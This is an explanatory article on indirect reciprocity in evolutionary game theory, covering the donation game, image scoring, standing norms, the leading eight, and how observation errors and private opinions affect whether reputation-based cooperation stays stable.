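# Indirect reciprocity: reputation norms, gossip and the cost of observing others

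## The donation game and the parts of a reputation system

Indirect reciprocity is cooperation based on reputation. One person helps another, third parties learn of it, and one of them later helps the helper. Evolutionary biologists use the idea to explain why humans cooperate so widely with people who aren't their relatives. Economists use it to explain why strangers trade honestly in markets where the same buyer and seller seldom meet twice. Both fields are trying to explain why people give something up to help someone who will never be able to help them in return.

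### Direct and indirect reciprocity

People who meet often have a simple reason to help each other. A helps B today because B can help A tomorrow, and A can stop if B doesn't. Biologists call this direct reciprocity. Robert Trivers brought it into evolutionary theory with *The evolution of reciprocal altruism* (1971), which applied one model to human beings, cleaning symbioses and warning cries in birds. In its best-known strategy, Tit For Tat, a player helps at the first meeting and then copies the partner's previous move. Direct reciprocity requires the same two individuals to keep meeting, so it doesn't explain why people help strangers they won't meet again.

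In indirect reciprocity, someone other than the recipient returns the help. For example, A helps B, C sees it, and C later helps A. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* distinguishes this from direct reciprocity by whether cooperation relies on a group's collective memory or on each individual's memory of a partner.

The modern idea of indirect reciprocity goes back to the evolutionary biologist Richard Alexander. In *Darwinism and Human Affairs* (1979), he separated rewards that come from the recipient of help from rewards that come from other people or society at large. In *The Biology of Moral Systems* (1987), he built a theory of morality on this distinction. He argued that people gain and lose through the reputations they earn in everyday dealings, and that moral systems are systems of indirect reciprocity. He thought of indirect reciprocity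 as "direct reciprocity occurring in the presence of interested audiences", meaning neighbours who watch one another to decide whom to deal with later. Alexander's *A Biological Interpretation of Moral Systems* raises the possibility that morality arose as a force for cohesion within human groups and against other groups.

In *The basis of morality*, the mathematician Karl Sigmund (2015) describes two ways Alexander thought a helper could be helped in return. In the first, A helps B, B helps C, and C helps A. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson later analysed such rings and found them fragile, since one broken link stops the help for everyone. In the second, C sees A help B and then helps A, and A helps C in return. Observation thus lets C pick a reliable partner for direct reciprocity. Later modellers removed the last step, A's help to C, by assuming that no two players ever meet again. C could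 still benefit from helping A, because D would see it and help C. Researchers now usually mean this simpler version when they speak of indirect reciprocity. They also leave out another benefit of helping that Alexander included, the success of the helper's own group in competition with others.

The term "indirect reciprocity" is sometimes also used for a different behaviour, in which people who have just been helped go on to help someone else. For example, a person is likely to hold a door for the next person after a stranger has held it for them. Nowak and Sigmund (2005), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity*, call this upstream reciprocity. It depends on the donor's own recent experience, not on the recipient's reputation.

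### The donation game

Nearly all the theory uses the donation game. Two players are drawn at random from a large population, one as the donor and the other as the recipient. The donor can help, which costs the donor c and gives the recipient b, or refuse, which leaves both payoffs unchanged. The benefit is larger than the cost, and both are positive (b > c > 0).

*Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) uses b = 5 and c = 1 in many of its simulations. With these values, a donor who helps ends with −1 and a donor who refuses ends with 0. The recipient makes no move, so nothing about the recipient can change this comparison. If the encounter is the only one, refusing is better for the donor by exactly c.

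If everybody reasons this way, everybody ends up worse off than if all had helped. If each player is donor once and recipient once, each ends up with 5 − 1 = 4 when all help and 0 when all refuse. When two players decide at the same moment whether to help each other, they face a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same numbers. Each gets 4 if both help and 0 if both refuse, but if only one helps, the helper loses 1 and the partner gains 5.

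In models of indirect reciprocity, each player plays many donation games, each with a new partner. The victim of a refusal therefore cannot retaliate, and any penalty has to come from later donors. If donors know something about the recipient's past, they can direct their refusals at the offender. Without such information, each player could help until somebody refuses them, and from then on refuse everyone. Nowak and Sigmund point out that this threat reaches the original offender only after many rounds, that it hurts many innocent people on the way, and that a single mistake can set it off.

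### Action rules and assessment rules

Most models reduce a person's past to one of two labels, good or bad. A player's strategy then consists of an action rule, which determines whom to help given the players' reputations, and an assessment rule, which determines the reputation a donor gets for an action.

Three action rules recur throughout the literature. ALLC players always help and ALLD players never do, so both ignore reputations, although others still judge them. Discriminators help recipients with a good reputation and refuse those with a bad one. Other rules also depend on the donor's own reputation. A donor might help whenever the recipient has a good reputation, and also whenever her own is bad, in the hope of repairing it. Donor and recipient can each be good or bad, so an action rule must specify whether to help in each of four situations, which gives 2⁴ = 16 possible rules.

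Assessment rules differ in how much an observer has to know. Suppose Ann refuses to help Ben.

- Under a first-order rule, the observer looks only at the act. Ann refused, and that settles her reputation.
- Under a second-order rule, Ben's reputation matters as well. The observer may think badly of Ann if Ben was good and excuse her if he was bad. The literature calls a refusal that observers excuse in this way justified defection.
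- Under a third-order rule, Ann's own earlier reputation also counts. Nowak and Sigmund give the example of a good person who stays good after refusing a bad one, while a bad person who does the same stays bad.

There are 4 possible assessment rules of the first order, 16 up to the second order and 256 up to the third. Combined with the 16 action rules, the 256 assessment rules yield 4,096 strategies. Many of these strategies make no sense, such as those that use a first-order rule under which only refusing to help earns a good name.

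An assessment rule and an action rule together make up a social norm, though many papers, including *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?* (Kawakatsu, Michel-Mata and colleagues, 2024), reserve "norm" for the assessment rule and treat the action rule as the player's strategy. The difference seldom matters for discriminators, whose action rule is always the same.

### How strategies spread

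In these models, strategies that earn more become more common, without players calculating what is best for them. This can represent biological evolution, where a payoff stands for offspring who inherit their parent's strategy, or cultural learning, where people copy those who do well. Hilbe and colleagues simulate copying one step at a time. In each step, a randomly chosen player usually looks at a random role model, and the higher the role model's payoff, the more likely the player is to adopt their strategy. Occasionally, the player tries a random strategy instead.

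For very large populations, modellers usually write the process as a replicator equation. The share x of players who use a strategy changes at the rate x(π − π̄), where π is the strategy's payoff and π̄ is the average payoff in the population. Kawakatsu and colleagues assume, as most modellers do, that reputations settle long before anybody changes strategy, so payoffs reflect the settled reputations.

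A population containing only ALLC and ALLD players illustrates the equation. Let x be the share of ALLC players, and count one turn in each role. Everyone receives 5x on average, because only ALLC players give. Giving reduces each ALLC player's payoff by 1, so ALLC earns 5x − 1, ALLD earns 5x, and the population average is 4x. The share of ALLC therefore changes at the rate x(5x − 1 − 4x) = −x(1 − x), which is negative as long as both types are present. ALLD takes over, and the average payoff of 4x falls towards 0.

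A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once common, it does better than any rare alternative. ALLC fails this test because a single ALLD player among helpers earns 5 while the others earn 4. ALLD passes because a rare helper among people who never help loses 1 each time and gets nothing back. Cooperation is hard to explain because no individual in a population of defectors can gain by starting to help, even though the population is badly off.

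Reputation changes the calculation because helping now affects whether a player receives help later. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, calculate V, the long-run advantage of being good over being bad, for a population of discriminators who share the same opinions and use a first- or second-order rule. In the next round, a player is the recipient with probability one half. A good recipient receives b, a bad one receives nothing, and both keep their labels, so the good player is ahead by b + V. Otherwise the player is the donor, whose new label depends only on the act and the recipient, so the advantage of having been good disappears. Hence V = ½(b + V), which gives V = b, the benefit of one extra act of help.

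If helping a good recipient earns a good label and refusing earns a bad one, the donor compares a cost of 1 now with a benefit of 5 later, and so is better off helping. The whole norm is stable only if discriminators are also better off refusing to help bad recipients.

A claim that a norm is stable applies only to a particular set of rivals. Glynatsi and colleagues test a norm only against players with other action rules, reasoning that one deviant cannot change an assessment the whole population shares. Sigmund (2015), in *Moral assessment and moral hazard in indirect reciprocity*, warns that a norm can resist every other action rule and still be displaced by people who use a different assessment rule.

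### Errors, and whose opinion counts

Real acts go wrong and observers make mistakes, so most models include errors at some rate μ. Glynatsi and colleagues distinguish three kinds.

An act can fail, as when Ann means to help Ben but has nothing to give, and it looks to observers like a refusal. Modellers usually assume that only intended help can fail, since refusing takes no resources. An observer can also misperceive an act, as when Ann refuses but Carl, watching from a distance, believes she helped. People who refuse have a motive to encourage this mistake. Finally, an observer can assign the wrong reputation. Carl sees correctly that Ann helped Ben, and under his rule she is good, but he records her as bad.

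Few models include all three kinds of error. *Stereotyping by strategy standing diversifies cooperation patterns in indirect reciprocity* (2026) combines failed acts with wrongly assigned reputations, while *Indirect reciprocity with Bayesian reasoning and biases* combines failed acts with misperceived ones. In the second model, if each error has a 2 per cent chance of occurring, an observer sees help where a donor intended it with probability 0.98 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.02, or about 96 per cent. The second product covers the case in which the help fails and the observer mistakes the failure for help.

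Errors in assigning reputations reduce the benefit of helping to earn a good one. If observers assign the wrong label with probability μ, a donor who helps a good recipient is labelled good with probability 1 − μ, and one who refuses is labelled good with probability μ. Among the discriminators described above, helping therefore raises a donor's payoff only if (1 − 2μ)b > c. At μ = 0.02 the left side is 4.8, far above the cost of 1.

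The damage an error does depends on who shares it. Under public assessment, all players hold the same opinion of each person. Modellers often arrange this by having one observer judge the donor and broadcast the verdict to everyone. If that observer is wrong, everyone holds the same wrong opinion, so the error causes no disagreement. Seller ratings that an auction site shows to all its users approximate public assessment.

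Under private assessment, each player keeps a separate list of who is good and who is bad. Hilbe and colleagues give an example with three players, two of whom regard the second player as good while the third regards him as bad. In their model, each bystander learns of an act with probability q, and each may misperceive it independently of the others. Two people can watch the same act, see it correctly, apply the same rule and still judge the donor differently because they already disagreed about the recipient. Such disagreements can multiply, which makes cooperation much harder to sustain under private assessment. Kawakatsu and colleagues also study an intermediate arrangement in which members of a group agree with each other but groups may disagree.

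With either kind of assessment, the share of opinions that are good, written h, is a convenient summary of a population's state. When opinions are public, h is the fraction of people with a good reputation.

### Four assessment rules

Four assessment rules are the most common. Under all of them, helping a good recipient earns a good reputation and refusing one earns a bad reputation. They differ only in how they judge donors who meet a bad recipient. Such a donor can help or refuse, and each act can be judged good or bad, so these four rules cover every combination. *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* (2026) uses this to code each rule as a pair of digits. Image scoring, which some papers call scoring, is first-order because its verdict depends only on the act. The other three are second-order.

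| Assessment rule | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good |
| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |

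## Image scoring: judging people only by whether they helped

Image scoring is the easiest of the four rules in the table for observers to apply, because it is the only first-order one. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, used it to show that cooperation can evolve even if no two players ever meet again. Later theorists mostly accepted their account of how reputation deters defectors, but objected mainly that under image scoring, people who refuse to help defectors damage their own reputations.

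### The 1998 model

Each player in the model has an image score that everyone knows. It starts at 0, rises by one when the player helps and falls by one when she refuses. Receiving help leaves it unchanged. Each player also inherits a threshold, and helps only recipients whose score is at least that high. In the simulations scores ran from −5 to +5, so a player with a threshold of −5 always helped (ALLC) and one with a threshold of +6 never did (ALLD). A player with a threshold of 0 was a discriminator who helped newcomers and anyone who had helped at least as often as they had refused.

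Nowak and Sigmund began with 100 players with random thresholds. They drew 125 pairs in each generation, so a player took part in 2.5 games on average, and they set the benefit at ten times the cost. Players left offspring in proportion to their payoffs. After 150 generations almost everyone had a threshold of 0, and after 166 no other strategy was left. Cooperation could win even with about two games per lifetime, when a defector can be punished only if he is a donor first and a recipient second, which has a one in four chance of happening.

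This cooperation didn't last once one offspring in a thousand took up a random strategy instead of its parent's. Over ten million generations, the population repeatedly cycled. Discriminators displaced defectors, thresholds drifted down until many players were helping almost everyone, and then the defectors came back. When Nowak and Sigmund removed ALLC players from the simulation, cooperation lasted much longer.

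They also ran a version in which only the recipient and about ten random onlookers learned of each act. Cooperative strategies (those with a threshold of 0 or less) made up on average 90 per cent of the population in groups of 20, 47 per cent in groups of 50 and 18 per cent in groups of 100. Ten onlookers are half of a group of 20 but a tenth of a group of 100, so donors in the larger group more often met recipients they knew nothing about.

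In another variant, when donors considered both their own score and the recipient's, they helped in 55 to 80 per cent of encounters, depending on the exact rule and on how much players knew. When they considered only their own score, they helped in fewer than 0.1 per cent. A donor who looks only at her own score treats helpers and defectors alike, so she gives nobody a reason to help.

### How much donors need to know

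Nowak and Sigmund derived a condition for cooperation from a simpler version with two labels. A player is good if she helped the last time she was a donor, and bad if she refused. A donor knows the recipient's label with probability q. Discriminators refuse recipients they know to be bad and help everyone else, including recipients whose label they don't know.

Suppose that everyone is a discriminator, everyone is good and nobody makes mistakes. Over one turn in each role, a player pays c and receives b, and so earns b − c. Now add a single ALLD player, who soon has a bad label. He pays nothing. Donors who know his label refuse him, and the others help him, so he earns (1 − q)b. He does worse than the discriminators if

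b − c > (1 − q)b, which simplifies to q > c/b.

With b = 5 and c = 1, donors must know the recipient's last act more than a fifth of the time for discriminators to earn more than a defector. If they know it 30% of the time (q = 0.3), the defector earns 3.5 and the discriminators earn 4. At q = 0.1, the defector earns 4.5, and defection spreads. Nowak and Sigmund pointed out that this condition, q > c/b, has the same form as Hamilton's rule in kin selection theory, under which help between relatives can evolve if their relatedness exceeds c/b.

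The calculation holds only if players live long enough for reputations to matter. If each round is followed by another with a fixed probability, and a player is equally likely to be donor or recipient in each, the average number of rounds must exceed (qb + c)/(qb − c). This minimum is 1.5 rounds when donors know every recipient's reputation and 9 when they know a quarter of them.

There must also be enough discriminators to begin with, because nobody else treats a good recipient better than a bad one. If discriminators are a share z of the population, a good label gives a player an extra qzb per turn as recipient. In a long game, this must exceed c. At q = 0.5, discriminators need to be more than 40 per cent of the population. A few discriminators among defectors therefore fail, even where a population made up entirely of discriminators would be safe.

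The assumption that discriminators help strangers has some justification. Nowak and Sigmund let discriminators differ in how readily they trusted a recipient they knew nothing about. Once discriminators of all kinds made up more than c/b of the population, the more trusting ones did better, because their first act of help to a stranger, which Nowak and Sigmund compared to an entrance fee, earned them a good label.

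A similar condition holds for computer programs that learn by trial and error which actions are rewarded. Geng, Chen and colleagues found in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) that such learners keep discriminating under image scoring if q times the weight they give to the next round's reward exceeds c/b. If that weight is 0.9, q must exceed about 0.22 instead of 0.2. The learners always refused bad recipients and had to learn only whether to help good ones, so they could not become ALLC players, who undermine image scoring.

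### Why refusing a bad recipient is costly

Suppose Ann is a discriminator and meets Ben, who is bad. If she refuses him, she saves c. But image scoring ignores Ben's reputation, so refusing him makes Ann bad too until she next helps someone. If she is a recipient before then, a discriminator who knows what she did will refuse her. In a population made up mostly of discriminators, she then loses an average of qb. With q = 0.5, Ann has saved 1 and lost 2.5, so she would have done better to help Ben.

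A donor gains by refusing to help a defector only if qb is less than c. But a good reputation is then worth less than the cost of earning it, so she also gains by refusing recipients with good reputations. If qb is greater than c, she loses by refusing anyone, even to punish a defector.

Nowak and Sigmund had noticed in 1998 that a discriminator pays for a refusal with her own score. Brandt and Sigmund (2005), in *The Good, the Bad and the Discriminator*, worked out the consequences for a population of ALLC players, ALLD players and discriminators in which intended help fails with probability μ. In a long game, ALLC players earn more than ALLD players by

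(1 − μ)[(1 − μ)qzb − c]

per round, counting one turn in each role. Discriminators also earn more than ALLD players, but only by this amount multiplied by 1 − q + qh, where h is the share of players with a good label. The multiplier is the probability that a discriminator tries to help. It is below 1 whenever donors know some labels and some of those labels are bad, so ALLC players then do better than discriminators wherever discriminators do better than defectors.

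ALLC's advantage over discriminators can be small. With q = 0.5 and μ = 0.02, in a population almost entirely of discriminators, about 96 per cent of players have a good label. ALLC players earn 1.42 more than defectors would and discriminators 1.39 more, so ALLC spreads slowly. As it does, fewer donors care about reputation and a good label becomes less valuable. ALLC stops spreading when discriminators have fallen to about 41 per cent of the population. At that point, the benefit of a good label equals the payoff given up to earn it, and all three strategies earn the same.

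Defectors are then no longer at a disadvantage. The population is at one end of a line of equilibria, all with the same share of discriminators but different proportions of ALLC and ALLD players. Brandt and Sigmund found that near the ALLC end the population recovers from small disturbances, while nearer the ALLD end a small loss of discriminators lets defectors take over. Nothing holds the population at any point on the line. Sigmund concludes that cooperation can last for some time in this model, but that random shocks will eventually end it.

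### What errors change

Without errors or defectors, nobody in a population of discriminators and ALLC players ever has a bad image, so discriminators never refuse to help anyone. The two strategies therefore earn the same, and ALLC can spread only by chance.

Nowak and Sigmund found that in this case the fate of defectors depends on how common discriminators are when the defectors arrive. In a game of exactly two rounds where donors know every label, again with b = 5 and c = 1, discriminators drive out defectors at once if they make up more than 40 per cent of the population. If they make up less than 25 per cent, defectors take over. Between these values, defectors at first replace ALLC players, but they then meet mostly discriminators and die out, leaving more discriminators than before. Frequent invasions by defectors can therefore protect cooperation by keeping the share of ALLC players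 from drifting too high.

Errors give ALLC a systematic advantage. When someone fails to help by mistake, they get a bad label. The next discriminator who knows about it refuses to help them and gets a bad label too, and so on. Brandt and Sigmund's equations imply that this chain reaction gets worse as donors become better informed. In a population of only discriminators, with μ = 0.02, the share of good players settles at 96 per cent when q = 0.5, at 83 per cent when q = 0.9 and at 33 per cent when q = 0.99. When q = 1 it falls to zero, and discriminators earn no more than defectors. Discriminators help recipients they don't know, and once everyone is bad, only this help can produce new good labels. The condition q > c/b sets a minimum for q, but when there are errors, a higher q isn't always better.

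*A tale of two defectors* (Panchanathan and Boyd, 2003) examines how errors affect image scoring and a strategy based on standing, which allows justified defection. In the model, all players move through the rounds together, each round is followed by another with a fixed probability, and intended help sometimes fails. Once errors were included, image scoring could no longer sustain cooperation, but the standing strategy was evolutionarily stable.

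Olof Leimar and Peter Hammerstein had reached a similar conclusion by simulation in *Evolution of cooperation through indirect reciprocity* (2001). They used graded scores, as in the original simulations, but divided the population into groups with some migration between them. They questioned why a donor should consider the recipient's score. The help she later receives depends on her own score, and under image scoring she raises it just as much by helping a defector as by helping anyone else. In their simulations, too, standing did better than image scoring.

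Leimar and Hammerstein's simulations allow many scores and a more complicated population, which makes it harder to tell which assumption produces the result. Panchanathan and Boyd's model is simpler, so the cause is clear. Errors give some players bad reputations, and discriminators lose reputation by refusing to help them.

### Conditions under which image scoring can persist

Nowak and Sigmund considered standing in 1998 and thought it a good approximation of how people behave, but they defended image scoring as a simpler rule that still works. They also noted that standing has a weakness when information is incomplete, because an observer who sees a refusal may not know whether the recipient deserved it, and a wrong guess can affect later judgments. Their argument is somewhat persuasive if people find second-order judgments difficult, as some experiments suggest. But a rule's simplicity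 does not stop ALLC players from spreading, so other defenders looked for conditions that would.

One such condition is that players come to know more people as they get older. Brandt and Sigmund (2005), in *Indirect Reciprocity, Image-Scoring and Moral Hazard*, showed that a mixture of discriminators and ALLC players can then resist defectors indefinitely. The likely reason is that a discriminator who is getting to know more people recognises more bad recipients each round and so refuses more often, while other donors still treat her according to her previous act, from a time when she refused less. She therefore saves a little more than she loses, which partly offsets the disadvantage of refusing. As a result, ALLC stops spreading while discriminators are still common enough for defectors to get lower payoffs than everyone else.

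The assumption is plausible for people who join a community and gradually get to know it. It doesn't make a population of only discriminators stable, since the stable state includes ALLC players, and it doesn't explain how discriminators become common. A population of defectors also remains stable.

The length of the game matters for a similar reason. In *The Good, the Bad and the Discriminator*, Brandt and Sigmund report that models with errors also produce a stable mixture of discriminators and ALLC players if the number of rounds is fixed in advance. In the last round, a discriminator can refuse a bad recipient without later penalty. The line of equilibria along which the population drifts until cooperation ends thus depends partly on the convenient assumption that the chance of another round and the chance of knowing a recipient never change.

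Other proposals make the rule itself more lenient. Sigmund describes a tolerant version of image scoring by the economist Ulrich Berger, in which a donor samples two of the recipient's past acts and overlooks a single refusal. Berger showed that this can sustain cooperation, although it is still a first-order rule. Graded scores help for the same reason. Someone who has helped many times loses only one point for a refusal, so a discriminator can refuse occasionally and still have a high score. Both versions need a longer memory than the two-label model, which keeps only the last act.

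Image scorers may also survive as a minority among people who use more information. Gaudeul, Keser and Müller (2019), in *The Evolution of Morals under Indirect Reciprocity*, analysed all 16 strategies open to a donor who knows what the recipient last did and what the person they did it to had done before. They allowed for errors and found two kinds of stable cooperation. When donors give up little relative to what recipients gain, ALLC players coexist with donors who refuse only those who have refused a helper. When donors give up more, two more strategies can join them, including the ordinary discriminator, who looks only at the recipient's last act. In both cases, cooperation depends on some donors distinguishing between people who refused a helper and people who refused a defector.

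## Standing and the leading eight norms

The economist Robert Sugden distinguished refusing a helper from refusing a defector in 1986, before image scoring was introduced, for two players who meet repeatedly. *Co-operation and limited rationality*, from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), describes his strategy T1, in which both players begin in good standing. T1 requires a player to help if her partner is in good standing or if she herself is not, and otherwise to refuse. She loses her good standing by refusing when T1 requires help, and regains it by helping once.

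T1 differs from Tit For Tat only after a mistake. Suppose Ann and Ben help each other every round, with b = 5 and c = 1, until Ann once fails to help by accident. She loses her good standing, so in the next round she must help, while Ben refuses without losing his. Then both help again. Under Tit For Tat, Ann would have refused in return, and the two would have kept taking turns refusing. Under T1, the mistake disturbs only two rounds, in which each of them earns 4 in total instead of 8.

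Sugden thought the number of rounds an offender must help to regain good standing was a matter of convention, so a strategy could require two or three instead of one. Players would deliberately refuse to help if the requirement were too low, but an offender might give up on regaining good standing and never help again if it were too high.

The same idea removes the main weakness of image scoring, under which Ann lost more in later help than she saved by refusing Ben. If observers treat her refusal as justified defection, she saves 1 and loses no later help. An ALLC player who meets Ben still gives up 1 to help him, and her reputation ends up no better than Ann's. Discriminators therefore earn more than ALLC players whenever some recipients are bad. Leimar and Hammerstein used a modified version of Sugden's rule in their simulations. In *Three essays on indirect reciprocity*, Marietta Leina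 (2024) found in laboratory games that Sugden's stricter original rule sustained reciprocal help better than a two-label form of image scoring.

### A search through 4,096 strategies

Many norms excuse justified defection. To find out which ones work, the theoretical biologists Ohtsuki and Iwasa (*How should we define goodness?*, 2004) examined all 4,096 combinations of an action rule with an assessment rule up to the third order.

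The 4,096 strategies are not all distinct, because "good" and "bad" are only labels. If everyone swapped the two words, both in judging and in acting, nobody's behaviour would change. Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Computational evolution of social norms in well-mixed and group-structured populations*, therefore count 2,080 distinct strategies. This is slightly more than half of 4,096 because 64 strategies stay the same when the labels are swapped.

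Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed public assessment. To succeed, a combination had to be evolutionarily stable against the other 15 action rules and keep cooperation high even when intended help sometimes failed and observers sometimes misreported an act. ALLC is not stable in this sense, and ALLD does not sustain cooperation. Eight combinations met both requirements, and Ohtsuki and Iwasa named them the leading eight.

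### The eight norms

Each cell of the table gives the act the norm prescribes, then the reputation a donor earns by helping, then the reputation she earns by refusing. For example, "refuse: bad / good" means the donor should refuse, and observers will regard her as bad if she helps and good if she refuses.

| Norm | Good donor, good recipient | Good donor, bad recipient | Bad donor, good recipient | Bad donor, bad recipient |
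|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 (standing) | help: good / bad | refuse: good / good | help: good / bad | help: good / bad |
| L2 (consistent standing) | help: good / bad | refuse: bad / good | help: good / bad | help: good / bad |
| L3 (simple standing) | help: good / bad | refuse: good / good | help: good / bad | refuse: good / good |
| L4 | help: good / bad | refuse: good / good | help: good / bad | refuse: bad / good |
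| L5 | help: good / bad | refuse: bad / good | help: good / bad | refuse: good / good |
| L6 (stern judging) | help: good / bad | refuse: bad / good | help: good / bad | refuse: bad / good |
| L7 (staying) | help: good / bad | refuse: good / good | help: good / bad | refuse: bad / bad |
| L8 (judging) | help: good / bad | refuse: bad / good | help: good / bad | refuse: bad / bad |

L1 is Sugden's T1 applied to changing partners. L3 and L6 are the only second-order norms in the table.

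Ohtsuki and Iwasa (2006), in *The leading eight*, describe successful norms as nice, retaliatory, apologetic and forgiving. Murase and Hilbe (2023), in *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic rules*, express what the eight have in common as four principles:

- Maintenance of cooperation: good donors help good recipients and stay good.
- Identification of defectors: donors who refuse good recipients become bad.
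- Justified punishment: good donors refuse bad recipients and stay good.
- Apology and forgiveness: bad donors help good recipients and become good again.

The first two principles give donors a reason to help, and the other two keep errors from spreading. Suppose errors have left a few players with bad labels. Under image scoring, discriminators who refuse these players become bad themselves, so on average one new bad label appears for each one that disappears, and further errors add to the total. Under the leading eight, donors who refuse a bad recipient stay good, so the bad labels disappear without being replaced.

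If everyone in a population is a discriminator and observers assign the wrong label with probability μ but make no other mistakes, the share of good labels, h, settles at one half under image scoring, however small μ is. It settles at 1 − μ under simple standing or stern judging.

Shunning has the same problem as image scoring, because observers label anyone who has just met a bad recipient as bad. Its share of good labels is also one half, so discriminators refuse half the time. This explains why shunning isn't among the leading eight even though it can be stable. In *Global analyses of evolutionary dynamics and exhaustive search for social norms* (2007), Ohtsuki and Iwasa followed mixtures of ALLC players, ALLD players and discriminators under all 16 second-order assessment rules. Only simple standing, stern judging and shunning made discriminators evolutionarily stable. Under the other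 13 rules, including image scoring, defectors eventually invaded.

The leading eight differ only in how donors should treat bad recipients and how observers judge them for it. Depending on the norm, observers may judge a donor good or bad in three cases: when a good donor helps a bad recipient, when a bad donor helps a bad recipient, and when a bad donor refuses to help a bad recipient. These three judgments can be combined in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways, one for each norm.

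The norms in the table also differ in what bad donors do when they meet bad recipients, but this follows from the verdicts. Under L1 and L2, helping makes such a donor good and refusing leaves her bad, so she helps. Under the other six norms, she gains nothing by helping and may lose the chance to become good, so she refuses.

### The long-term value of a good reputation

Whether a good label is worth giving up c depends on V, the long-run advantage of having one. For discriminators under a second-order norm, V equals b. The other six norms are third-order, so a player's own reputation can also affect whether she helps and how observers judge her actions. Glynatsi and colleagues derive V for these norms too.

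In the next round, a good player and a bad player each have a one-half chance of being the recipient. Let s be the probability that donors help a good recipient minus the probability that they help a bad one. Recipients keep their labels, so in that role the good player is ahead by sb + V.

Otherwise each is the donor. Let t be how much more likely a good donor is to help than a bad one, and m how much more likely a good donor is to have a good label afterwards. The good player pays tc more on average, but she keeps a share m of her advantage, so she is ahead by mV − tc. Putting the two cases together,

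V = ½(sb + V) + ½(mV − tc), which gives V = (sb − tc)/(1 − m).

The number m measures how long a label lasts. If bad players take a long time to recover, m is high and a good reputation is worth more.

With public opinions and very rare errors, almost all donors and recipients are good. Good donors help good recipients and refuse bad ones, so s = 1. Under all eight norms, both good and bad donors help good recipients and have a good label afterwards, so t = 0 and m = 0. Therefore, V = b.

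Glynatsi and colleagues then check each of the four situations in the table. Helping is a donor's best choice if the resulting increase in her chance of a good label, multiplied by V, exceeds c. Again let b = 5 and c = 1. A donor who helps a good recipient gives up 1 for a label worth 5. A good donor who helps a bad recipient loses 1 under L1, L3, L4 and L7, because she would have stayed good without helping. Under L2, L5, L6 and L8 she loses 6: 1 from helping and 5 from losing her good label. When both players are bad, helping gains the donor 4 under L1 and L2 but loses her at least 1 under the others.

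The prescribed act is therefore best in all four situations as long as b > c. This holds by definition in the donation game, so the leading eight are stable in every such game if opinions are public and errors are rare enough.

Murase and Hilbe found 16 other norms, which they called the secondary sixteen, that sustain full cooperation only if its benefit is more than twice its cost (b > 2c). Under these norms, bad players recover more easily because a bad donor refuses a good recipient and becomes good by doing so. Being bad is then less of a disadvantage. The bad player misses b as a recipient, but as a donor she saves the c that a good player would have spent, so V is only b − c. A donor helps a good recipient only if b − c > c.

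### How errors tighten the condition

More frequent errors make the condition for stability stricter. Suppose that observers assign a wrong label with probability μ, that intended help fails with probability μ, and that observers mistake a refusal for help with probability μ. From the result of Glynatsi and colleagues, simple standing and stern judging are then stable if

b/c > 1/[(1 − 2μ)(1 − μ)²].

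The factor 1 − 2μ comes from wrong labels, as in the simpler condition (1 − 2μ)b > c. One factor of 1 − μ comes from refusals that look like help, which earn some refusers a good label. The other arises because the help a donor hopes to receive later can fail, which reduces the value of a good reputation to (1 − μ)b. The chance that her own help fails doesn't change her decision, because when it fails she avoids the cost as well as losing the credit.

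For cooperation to be stable, the benefit b must be at least 1.08 times the cost c when μ, the rate of each kind of error, is 2 per cent. The minimum rises to 1.54 times at 10 per cent, 2.60 times at 20 per cent and 5.10 times at 30 per cent. With b = 5 and c = 1, cooperation stays stable until μ reaches almost 30 per cent.

The value of a good reputation under the six third-order norms depends on how many players are good. If μ = 0.1 and, for simplicity, wrong labels are the only errors, V is still 5 under simple standing and stern judging, but 4.6 under L1. One donor in ten is bad, and bad donors help bad recipients under L1, so a bad player still gets some help. She also has to help bad recipients whom a good donor would refuse, which partly offsets this benefit. Under L7, a bad donor who meets a bad recipient stays bad whatever she does, so bad labels last longer and V rises to about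 5.5.

Glynatsi and colleagues found that L7 stays stable over the widest range of error rates, although many earlier simulations had found stern judging to be the most successful of the eight norms.

### When a good person helps a known defector

Stern judging and simple standing are stable under the same condition. They differ only in how observers judge donors who help a bad recipient. Suppose Ann is good and helps Ben, who everyone knows is a defector. Under simple standing, she stays good and loses only the cost of helping. Under stern judging, she becomes bad, and the next discriminator who meets her refuses to help her and stays good.

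Ann's help reduces Ben's penalty for defecting, and if too many people behave like her, defectors do better than discriminators. That is a reason to punish her, though it seems harsh to punish generosity. Under simple standing, observers don't change her reputation, so only the payoff she gives up by helping discourages her. Under stern judging, she also loses later help.

For example, if observers in a population of discriminators assign the wrong label 2 per cent of the time and there are no other errors, 2 per cent of recipients are bad. Over one turn as donor and one as recipient, a rare ALLC player under simple standing earns 0.02 less than the discriminators, which is the cost of helping those recipients. Under stern judging she earns about 0.12 less, because she also spends more time with a bad reputation.

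In an infinitely large population, either disadvantage would keep ALLC players out. In a finite one, chance can outweigh a small disadvantage, so ALLC players are more likely to spread under simple standing. If they become common enough, defectors can then spread too.

Glynatsi and colleagues compared the payoff of players who followed each norm with the average payoff of rare players using each of the 15 other action rules. They set b to 1 and the cost to 0.2 or 0.6, and made each kind of error occur 10 per cent of the time. At both costs, players lost more by departing from stern judging than from simple standing, which they suggest could explain why stern judging does so well in simulations. Twelve of the 15 other action rules involve helping some bad recipients, which stern judging treats more harshly than simple standing does. ALLD players never help anyone, so stern judging has little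 advantage over simple standing against them.

The explanation is plausible, but comparing payoffs against rare deviants doesn't show how a population changes once those deviants become common. It also applies only to public assessment, and stern judging performs badly when opinions are private.

### Shared opinions, a shared norm and free information

The result that the leading eight need only b > c assumes that everyone has the same opinion of each person, so a discriminator always knows which refusals others will excuse. When Ohtsuki and Iwasa allowed even a low rate of private errors under simple standing, stern judging and shunning, discriminators no longer kept ALLC players out, and the two types settled into a stable mixture.

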